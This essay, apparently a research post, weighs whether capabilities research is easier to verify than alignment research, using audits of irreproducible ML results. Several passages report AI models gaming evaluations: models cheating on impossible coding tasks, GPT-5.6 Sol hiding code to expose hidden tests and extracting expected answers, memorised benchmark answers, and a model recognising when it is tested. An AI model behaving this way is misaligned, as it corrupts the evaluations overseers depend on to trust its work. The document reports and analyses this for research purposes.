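# What irreproducible machine learning results imply for automating capabilities and alignment research

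## The claim that capabilities research is easier to verify

Most published findings in machine learning are comparisons. A team changes how a system learns, measures the system with and without the change, and reports an improvement. When other people rerun these comparisons more carefully, many of the improvements shrink, and some vanish.

For a long time, irreproducible machine learning results were mainly a concern about good scientific practice. They matter more now because AI companies are starting to hand research over to AI systems. A common argument about the risks of doing so rests on the claim that people can quickly and reliably tell whether work to make AI more capable has succeeded, but often cannot do so for work to make AI safe. This claimed difference is the *verifiability gap*.

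### Two fields and their automation

*Capabilities research* aims to make AI systems more able, or cheaper to train and run. Examples include building a better coding model and cutting the cost of training by a third. *Alignment research* aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to show that they do. Without this evidence, a developer has no sound basis for releasing even a well-behaved system. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, counts several areas as alignment, including oversight and honesty, robustness (predictable behaviour in new situations) and interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model).

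The border between capabilities and alignment research is blurry. A method that makes a model follow instructions more closely arguably belongs to both. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin (2026) suggests that the distinction points at the difference between "getting what you can measure, or getting what you want". Used as a definition, this would settle in advance whether capabilities research is easier to verify, because capabilities research would be the pursuit of measurable things. Defining the fields by their purpose leaves that question open.

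An *AI research agent* is an AI system that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and reports results with little human help. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP, Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, described a plan to train a roughly human-level alignment researcher and give it as many alignment tasks as possible. For capabilities research, Lermen cites a forecast by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that there will be an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Lermen also reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

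### One result, four claims

Suppose a team has a new method for training a language model. On a set of exam questions, a model trained with the new method scores 71 and one trained with the old method scores 70.

Each model is produced by a *training run*, which starts with random values for the model's internal numbers, shows the model data in a random order, and adjusts the numbers after each batch to reduce the model's errors. The *random seed* is the number that determines the starting values and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different model with a slightly different score. The *baseline* is the old method that the new method has to beat. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. If a team has spent months adjusting its method while watching a benchmark, its choices will have come to fit those particular tasks, so a careful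 team also keeps a *held-out test*, a set of tasks used only to check the final result.

What has the team found? There are at least four answers, and they need different evidence.

The most modest kind of claim is a *score claim*, that a given system got a given score on a given test. To check it, someone loads the saved model and runs the test again, which takes little time or money for an ordinary benchmark. The claim remains true even if the test questions leaked into the training data, although a leak would invalidate most of the conclusions people want to draw from the score.

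The team will usually want to make a *comparison claim*, which states that the new method beats the old one because of the named change. Running the exam again on the same two models cannot check this, because the uncertainty comes from training them. Suppose, with invented but ordinary numbers, that the two methods are equally good and that each method's scores follow a bell curve across training seeds, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.4 points, and the new method will lead by a point or more in roughly 24% of such pairs. If the team instead trains each method with five seeds and compares the averages, the standard deviation of the difference falls to √(2/5), about 0.63 points, and luck alone produces a lead that large only about 6% of the time.

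Running more seeds only controls for luck. If the team tried thirty settings for its own method and left the baseline on its defaults, the one-point gain may come from the extra tuning, and it will reappear with every seed. If the new model also had cleaner training data, the gain is real, but the team has credited the wrong change. A full check therefore requires retraining both methods several times, tuning them equally hard, and changing one thing at a time. This takes many times more compute than running the trained models on the benchmark again.

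A *transfer claim* states that the result holds on other data, on other models or at a larger scale. The held-out test covers only new questions of the same kind. To test the claim beyond that, someone has to repeat the whole comparison on another model, or on one a hundred times larger, and this gets more expensive the more the new setting differs from the original. The repeat is necessary because a real improvement on a small model may add nothing to a large one.

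The last claim is the *end-goal claim*, that the result serves the field's final aim of making systems more useful, or safe when deployed. An exam score is weak evidence for this even when every other claim holds. *Benchmarking real work*, a proposal on the discussion site LessWrong, warns that benchmarks such as HCAST, a collection of tasks for testing AI agents, contain too few tasks that are hard to grade, and so might overestimate what agents can do on long jobs. The direct way to check usefulness is to give people the system and see whether they get more done.

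Alignment researchers make the same four claims. For example, on a test of honesty instead of the exam, a new method might produce truthful answers 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the old one. Rerunning the test, retraining with more seeds and repeating the comparison on another model all work the same way as for the exam, and should take about as much effort. It is harder to verify that the model will stay honest in real use, where lying might be advantageous and nobody is testing it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on AI agents that worked on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. It acknowledges that these evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and that nobody tested whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

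### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, terms it takes from a 2024 post by Leike. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. *Fuzzy* tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

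A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. It is difficult to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether a labeller got it right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more people to judge these tasks doesn't help much if they share the flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues hold that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. That may well be right, but both fields contain both crisp and fuzzy tasks, and they themselves point out that apparently crisp work is full of judgement calls. Someone who automates red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) still has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the system did. In the exam example, getting the 71 is crisp, but deciding whether the baseline had a fair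 chance is much less so, because experts can disagree about how much tuning is enough, and a careless choice can't be detected from the final number.

### The argument in premises

With these terms in hand, the argument for a verifiability gap goes as follows:

1. Capabilities research aims at things that researchers can measure.
2. Measurement gives fast and reliable feedback, both for training AI research agents and for choosing among their outputs.
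3. Nobody can safely measure the outcome that decides whether alignment research has succeeded.
4. So automation will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues support the premise about measurable aims by describing how developers train a model, evaluate it against a benchmark, update the training process and repeat. Lermen applies the premise to training agents. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to do what earned it. When a computer can work out the reward automatically, for example by running a program's tests on the agent's repair, the agent can practise an enormous number of times without human review. Lermen's example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repair jobs in real software projects. When it was released in 2024, the strongest publicly reported model solved about 20% of it,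 and by early 2026 several systems had passed 85%. Scores also help with selection. If agents propose a hundred changes to a training recipe, the team can rank them by benchmark result and read only the top few.

Lermen overstates the case by listing "the inability of a model to fake high performance" among the advantages of capabilities work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but an automatic grader that relies on the tests would reward any cheat that worked.

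The other weak spot seems more serious. The rise in SWE-bench Verified results is a series of score claims, which shows that developers can train models to do well at something a computer can grade. A research agent instead needs feedback on whether a particular idea made a particular difference, which is a comparison claim. Griffin concedes that the quality of a research idea is hard to evaluate in isolation, but answers that it eventually shows up as better benchmark performance. That may be true, but feedback would be much slower if "eventually" meant twenty runs on a full-size model rather than one run with one seed.

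The premise about alignment is better supported. Bowkis and colleagues write that alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model takes misaligned actions, but nobody can deploy a sufficiently dangerous system to find out. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as behavioural tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the proxies show. Lermen adds that properties like non-deception or corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction) are hard to define, let alone score, and that models can notice they are being tested. Anthropic probed the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of this awareness in 29% of test transcripts, while the model mentioned it in only about 1%. A good score on an honesty test means less if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

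This conclusion is mainly Lermen's, and he presents it as a possibility. Bowkis and colleagues instead worry that automated alignment research will produce convincing safety assessments that are wrong. Griffin doubts that "as fast as" is the right comparison, since the two fields have no common unit of progress; what matters is whether people solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level. The inference also assumes that the bottleneck in research is getting feedback. Lermen's own simple model of accelerating progress assumes that agents get past slow experiments, finite data and limited hardware. If researchers have to confirm an improvement in a large training run, they still have to wait for that run, even if scoring a small model takes little compute.

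The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts only part of the argument. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he separates research where people check whether a number went up from "normal science", where they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, and from conceptual research, where they have little to go on except thinking. He grants that capabilities research has a lot of the number-driven kind, but says it also includes some normal science. Much of alignment research is normal science too, he says, and people have a fairly good record of evaluating that. He adds that evaluation problems can also slow the automation of capabilities research. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy argues in reply that capabilities work can fall back on objective measures such as revenue, while alignment has only fallible human judgement.

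That reply is about end goals, and it may be correct. But the overall argument takes its evidence that capabilities research is easy to check mostly from score claims, and its evidence that alignment research is hard to check mostly from end-goal claims. Comparing the easiest check in one field with the hardest in the other will show a gap, but we can infer little from its size about the comparison and transfer claims in between. Researchers in both fields rely on those claims when they decide what to try next, and published machine learning results have tended to fail on them.

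Capabilities results often fail to hold up, which raises two questions. How much of the verifiability gap remains when we compare the same kind of claim in both fields? And will AI research agents repeat, worsen, or eliminate the faults behind those failures, given that an agent can run twenty seeds and tune a rival's baseline with little human time?

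## Where capabilities results have failed to hold up

The argument for a verifiability gap assumes that capabilities research aims at things researchers can measure, and that measuring them gives fast and reliable feedback. Published results can test both assumptions, because other people have rechecked many of those results.

In 2018 Henderson and colleagues showed that changing only the random seeds could make one reinforcement learning algorithm look like two different ones. In 2019 Edward Raff reported reproducing 162 of 255 machine learning papers, or about 64%. Most newer checks of published results come from people who already suspected a problem, so they are better evidence of how results fail, and by how much, than of how often.

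### Scores on coding tests

Lermen's example of fast feedback was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software bugs. Each of its 500 problems pairs a bug in an open-source Python project with the tests that came with the human fix. A model is given the code and a description of the bug, but not the tests, and it solves the problem only if its fix passes all of them. To assemble the set, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

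OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark, covering 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found 59.4% of the problems so faulty that even the best model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. For 35.5% of the 138, the tests require details that the problem never mentions. One set of tests requires a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses another name fails. For another 18.8%, the tests check features that the description leaves out. In one case, the human programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the description given to the model mentions only one of them.

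The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. A model that could repair every fault but could not guess the missing details would therefore score about 84%. The scores above 85% that Lermen cites suggest that some models had information that was missing from the problem statements.

OpenAI found direct evidence that models had remembered answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen by 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory alone could therefore produce a gain that large,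 but older models may have remembered some answers too, so we can't conclude that it explains the whole rise.

Other developers' models had the same advantage. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number.

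OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later had to withdraw the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

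Either count of broken tasks casts doubt on the top score. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes must have come on broken tasks. If the human engineers were right, the minimum is 105. Models may have earned some of these passes without cheating, because some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept an incomplete repair, but other passes probably involved it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

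The models did achieve the reported scores, but people infer too much from them. OpenAI itself now says that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. This is a serious problem for the premise that capabilities researchers can measure what they aim for, since they were aiming for models that write better software.

Sometimes the measurement itself is open to dispute. In June 2026 METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes successfully half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests,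 and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts when estimating the time horizon.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

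The middle estimate is so imprecise because excluding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. How cheating is counted also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, but counting the cheats as successes would put GPT-5.6 more than twenty times ahead.

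METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post, though METR says their review changed no conclusions. An outside check that relies on the developer's own numbers is much weaker than readers would expect of a "measurement". It also depends on human judgement about which shortcuts a task allowed.

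### Comparisons between training methods

A claim that one model is better than another needs reliable scores for both and a fair comparison between them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) examined both requirements for the common claim that further training has made a small language model better at mathematics. Some of the training methods use reinforcement learning, and others use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here from a stronger model.

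A popular test is AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same trained model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The seed in this study controls those choices, not training. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each problem, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8.4 points. Real tests mix problems that the model nearly always solves with problems it almost never solves, which lowers the figure somewhat. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the widely used model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B ten times, it averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

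If the scores follow a bell curve, two single runs of this model will differ by five points or more almost half the time. The computing setup adds more noise. Moving a model to another computing cluster changed its score by up to 8%, and switching between two common programs for running the test lowered another model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on the same equipment, running each model ten times with settings that suited it. They included AIME'25, a newer set of problems that developers had had less opportunity to tune against. The table gives some of the average scores, with the starting model's first and the further-trained model's second.

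| Trained model | Method | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 |
| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| LIMR | reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| OpenThinker | supervised fine-tuning | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

The Open-RS models' reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests have almost entirely disappeared. LIMR gained ten points on the older problems and none on the newer ones, as one would expect if its developers had fitted their choices to the older set. Hochlehnert and colleagues count FastCuRL as overfitted too, but that case is less clear. It kept 4.7 points of a 7.6-point lead, and with this much noise that could easily be a real improvement. DeepScaleR's gains held up, as did those from supervised fine-tuning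 in general, with OpenThinker gaining about 18 points on both sets.

A careful retest can therefore show which gains hold up, but this one covers only part of the comparison claim. Each row represents one trained model, so averaging the ten runs reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

Luck does not always explain why a gain disappears. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, the Open-RS developers had averaged over 32 answers to each problem, which should reduce the noise from random variation in the model's answers to about one point. A missing gain of ten points or more must have another cause, such as the way the developers measured the starting model.

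In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked for this kind of fault in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Several of the papers had startling conclusions, such as that a model improves when it receives random rewards. In most of the seven, the size of the improvement was unclear because the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the models' developers had published or standardised tests produced. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

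Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can solve 60 out of 100 problems but writes 20 of its solutions in a form that the grading program does not recognise, so it scores 40. Training then teaches it the right form but slightly damages its mathematics, and it scores 58. The researchers report an 18-point gain from their method, when a clearer instruction about the form of the answer would have given them 20 points. Running more seeds would only make them more confident in the method, because the gap between 40 and 58 is reproducible.

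The seven papers were picked for their popularity, so they are not a representative sample of the field, and Prabhu worked on both of these studies, so they are not fully independent. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) also examines several of the surprising results, including the claim that training on a single example can do as much as training on an entire dataset. It links the conflicting conclusions about them to how well the model matches the task. If that is right, a result could hold up against a fair baseline on one model and still mislead anyone who tried it on another.

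### Speed-ups and the size of the model

The cost of training seems much more straightforward to measure. An *optimizer* is the rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers after each batch of data. AdamW has long been the standard for language models, and any optimizer that reached the same quality with less data or computing would save money on every training run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten rivals to AdamW, most of them said to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

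They compared ten alternatives with AdamW, five of them from that list, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. To measure a speed-up, they first worked out how *loss*, a model's error in predicting text, falls under AdamW as training data grows. They used this to calculate how much data AdamW would need to match a rival's result. If a rival reaches some loss after 10 billion words and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

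Much of the work went into tuning. For each optimizer, the researchers varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the final loss, and repeated the process until no change helped. This showed that the usual baseline, AdamW, had been poorly tuned. Many earlier papers had taken its settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On a model with 100 million parameters, correcting just the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) made AdamW up to twice as fast. The speedups claimed for most of the new optimizers were no larger than this.

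No rival achieved a speed-up of more than 1.4 times over the tuned baseline, and the advantage shrank as the models grew. The speed-up from Muon, one of the strongest rivals, fell from between 1.3 and 1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's lower loss no longer came with better benchmark scores. With the largest data budget, the Muon model averaged 66.98% over ten benchmarks and the AdamW model 67.15%. Wen and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

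However, in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that Muon's speed-up stayed at about 1.4 times instead of fading on the larger models. They think that earlier teams chose poor settings for the larger models, where thorough tuning takes too much compute and researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

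The extrapolation matters because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss *L* is proportional to compute *C* raised to the power −α, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute about 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05 for language models, and at that value a 2% difference in loss looks like a 40% difference in compute. A 1.4× speed-up may therefore rest on a difference in loss of about 1.7%, and a 1.1× speed-up on about 0.5%. A slightly wrong setting can easily create or hide a difference this small.

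The suspect setting for Muon is *weight decay*, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every training step. Wen and colleagues had concluded that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning as models grew. Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay should be inversely proportional to the model's width. When they instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speed-up on the 1.4-billion-parameter model dropped below 1.1.

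Three of the original team later reached a similar result. Their June 2026 sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), again found that ordinary Muon gained only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. Replacing weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of the model's weights constant raised the gain to 20 to 30%. This larger gain also seems to depend on the setting. On a public benchmark where entrants compete to reach a fixed loss in the fewest steps, tuned Muon and modified Muon both took 3,325 steps, and the modified version's final loss was lower by less than 0.001. In the sequel's run at 8 billion parameters, modified Muon beat AdamW, but people chose the settings for both by hand, which is the weakness the first study had set out to remove.

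Besides tuning, differences in batch size may cause studies to disagree. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, from the same year as the first study, ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect this is largely because Semenov's team trained on much smaller batches of data, which suited its more limited hardware.

All of these groups ran systematic comparisons, and they still disagree about whether Muon's advantage is nearer 10% or 40% on models of about a billion parameters. Commercial models can be far larger. Qiu and colleagues point out that developers have trained trillion-parameter models with Muon, so it clearly works at that size. Measuring how much it saves there would require training a second such model with a well-tuned AdamW, and the cost makes that unattractive.

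### A speed-up that anyone can time

Some comparisons are as easy to check as the argument requires. In June 2026 Anthropic described a task in which its models must speed up a piece of training code. Timing the code measures the speed-up directly. If the original takes 60 minutes and the new version takes 20, the new version is three times as fast, and small variations in timing can't account for that difference.

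This case is much simpler than the optimizer studies, which also measured speed-ups. The baseline is the code that the model received, so nobody needs to argue about how well it was tuned. More importantly, a change that only makes the same calculation run faster does not change the trained model. The checker has to confirm this, because an agent could also save time by quietly training the model less, but comparing the two trained models is straightforward. A new optimizer, by contrast, changes what the model learns, and its value depends on small differences in final loss between runs that each need their own tuning.

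Even a large speed-up is weak evidence that the same change will help other code. If the original code was inefficient, a threefold speed-up may come from fixing mistakes that a company's engineers removed from their own systems years ago. That the improvement carries over is a transfer claim, but the engineers can test this too by making the change and timing it. A good deal of capabilities research is like this, and for that work the premise that feedback is fast and reliable seems right.

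Only some capabilities claims are easy to check. Researchers can easily check a score claim if they agree on what counts as a pass, and a comparison claim if the change only makes the same calculation take less compute. When the change affects what the model learns, a quick comparison is often wrong, and a reliable one requires tuning both methods equally and training each several times. Transfer claims are even harder to check because the decisive test takes the most compute at the model sizes that matter most.

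End-goal claims are not easy to check either. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI pointed to GDPval, a benchmark whose tasks professionals write in private and whose solutions trained reviewers grade as a whole. This approach depends on expert judgement, which capabilities research was supposed not to need, and OpenAI calls it resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

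## Whether unreliable capabilities results put the two fields on a level

OpenAI's growing reliance on expert reviewers suggests an objection to the claim that capabilities results are easier to verify than alignment results. Capabilities researchers can measure their results, but the measurements are often misleading, so measuring a result isn't enough to verify it. If both fields struggle to verify their results, the verifiability gap between them may be much smaller than people claim.

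### The objection

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on automating research, develops this objection most fully. It grants that AI safety has one unusually hard question, whether people can safely build a superintelligence (an AI far more able than any human). It argues that everything short of that is about as hard to evaluate as work in other fields. Reviewers can check whether a safety paper is technically correct and estimate how much further work it will lead to. They can also tell whether a tool does its job under given assumptions about where the danger lies, but they can't easily judge whether those assumptions are right. The essay's example is AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The paper that launched it was clearly influential, since a new subfield grew out of it, but people can still doubt that it will make a catastrophe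 less likely.

The essay argues that the important question in capabilities research is "which line went up", although people often describe the field as just "line go up". It warns of leaked test questions, overfitting, and benchmarks that researchers pick because they make a method look good. It also cites ChatGPT's sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. According to the essay, the only ultimate test of a technique is whether other people use it or build on it in the long run.

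This matters for automation because developers would like to train research agents on whether their research succeeded. They can't use "does this solve alignment" as a training signal, but they can't use "does this cure Alzheimer's" either, because the answer takes years to arrive. Similarly, a capabilities researcher can't delay an agent's training until the next full-size model shows whether the agent's idea helped. In each case the agent has to learn from a quicker substitute, and it may learn to satisfy the substitute instead of doing good research. The essay predicts that AI companies will work hard on this problem for commercial reasons, and argues that there is a good chance their solutions will help automate safety research too.

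The essay accepts that feedback is quicker in machine learning than in most fields, and that agents trained only on narrow, easily scored tasks would probably speed up capabilities somewhat more than safety. It does not claim that the two fields are level. Arguing that the gap disappears would require relying much more heavily on the record of failed capabilities results than the essay does.

### Unchecked and uncheckable

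That record does not show that the two fields are on a level. We know that LIMR's ten-point gain in mathematics did not carry over to newer problems because someone tested the model on them. Before that, the claim was *unchecked*, meaning that a test could have settled it but nobody had run one. A claim is *uncheckable* if no test that anyone could run would settle it. Failed replications show that many capabilities claims had been unchecked, but they also show that those claims could be checked.

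Some claims fall between these two. Deploying a potentially dangerous system would test whether it is safe, but *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* classes tasks that require such a test as "unsafe to verify".

The number of visible failures in a field depends on how well people can check its claims as well as on how often those claims are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of published claims are wrong in each of two fields. Later checks expose half of the wrong claims in the first field but only one in twenty in the second, where checks are rarer or harder. Readers will see 20% of claims fail in the first field and 2% in the second, so the second will look ten times as reliable although its claims are wrong just as often. A shorter list of failed replications in alignment research would therefore not be reassuring.

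This reply defeats the claim that failed replications make capabilities research as hard to verify as alignment research. But a good part of the objection remains, because "someone could check it" covers everything from an afternoon's work to a second full-size training run. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and a new optimizer is said to cut that by 10%. Confirming the saving at full size means training another model with the old optimizer, carefully tuned, for $100 million or more, which is as much as the new optimizer would save over ten runs. Most companies would skip the check, and anyone who has to decide this year would, in practice, be unable to verify the claim.

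Slow checks are an even bigger problem for training agents. If an agent needs its reward within hours, a test that takes a year can't supply it, however conclusive the result. The objection seems right on this point, because the argument for the verifiability gap requires fast feedback on capabilities research, and many comparison and transfer claims can be checked, but not quickly.

A commenter on *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* used to work at METR and now builds systems in which AI optimizes a score. The commenter reports that almost every system ended up breaking or cheating its scoring rule. Each one looked finished on the first day but then needed about a month of corrections, and some may still be cheating undetected. One person's experience is weak evidence, but AI companies would happily accept a month of corrections to get a working research agent.

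Capabilities developers can also tolerate many unchecked claims. A team can adopt ten plausible changes at once, train the model, and see whether it improves overall. If it does, the team may not much care which changes caused the improvement. If the run fails, Carlsmith points out, they can try again. He contrasts this with a flaw in a *safety case*, the argument that a particular system is safe enough to use, where a mistake might be catastrophic and leave no second attempt. This point is about the consequences of errors rather than how hard they are to find, but the two are connected, since a developer who can safely fail can use failure as a test.

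### The same faults in alignment research

Much alignment research consists of training models and scoring them, so it should suffer from the same faults as capabilities research. The objection applies those faults only to capabilities research. If they lower our confidence in both fields by a similar amount, the difference between the fields stays about the same.

Noise is the easiest fault to demonstrate. Many safety benchmarks send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. A second language model judged whether each response was a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.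 Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests did not get the same verdict on all 20 attempts. At the highest temperature, changing only the seed altered the verdict for 13% to 24% of requests.

Some of this instability comes from the judge. On 154 requests, one of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave exactly the same response with all five seeds at temperature zero, yet the judge still gave mixed verdicts on nine of them. For the two models that a second judge also assessed, Larsen recalculated the results using only the responses on which both judges agreed, and the share of requests with changing verdicts fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Instability also varied with the kind of request. Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters,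 and larger ones may behave more consistently.

Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This seems unlikely for a model's overall refusal rate. Suppose that a quarter of the 876 requests were independent, fair coin-flips between refusing and complying, and that the model always treated the rest the same way. The overall compliance rate would then have a standard deviation of √(219 × 0.25) / 876, or about 0.8 percentage points. That is much smaller than the 4.8 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues found on AIME'24, because the safety score averages over 876 requests instead of 30 problems.

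However, safety researchers sometimes need to know more than the average. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 10% of the time, a single test will miss it nine times out of ten, but someone who sends the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting a harmful answer at least once. In Larsen's experiment, 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs produced full compliance at least once, and for the median pair among those 454, an attacker should expect to need only two attempts. Many of these pairs probably involved requests for copyrighted text, which had the highest compliance rate in the study. Even so, a claim that a model refuses a particular request is much less reliable than a claim that it refuses about 80% of a set of requests.

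Sampling more responses largely fixes the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority verdict of all 20 responses in 92.5% of cases, and the majority verdict of ten matched it in 97.8%. These safety claims, like the mathematics scores, had not been checked, and checking them takes little compute.

Researchers can't learn from repeated sampling whether a benchmark measures safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. For each of 26 chat models, it combined the results on 12 capabilities benchmarks into a single score, using the weighted sum that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The paper then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation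 of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
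| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA therefore correlated more strongly with general capability than a typical capabilities benchmark did with the others. If a developer's new model beat its old one on TruthfulQA, that was weak evidence of progress on honesty, since almost any more capable model would have done the same. Asking which line went up is therefore just as useful in alignment research. The benchmarks at the bottom of the table did not have this problem, but their results were more worrying because more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

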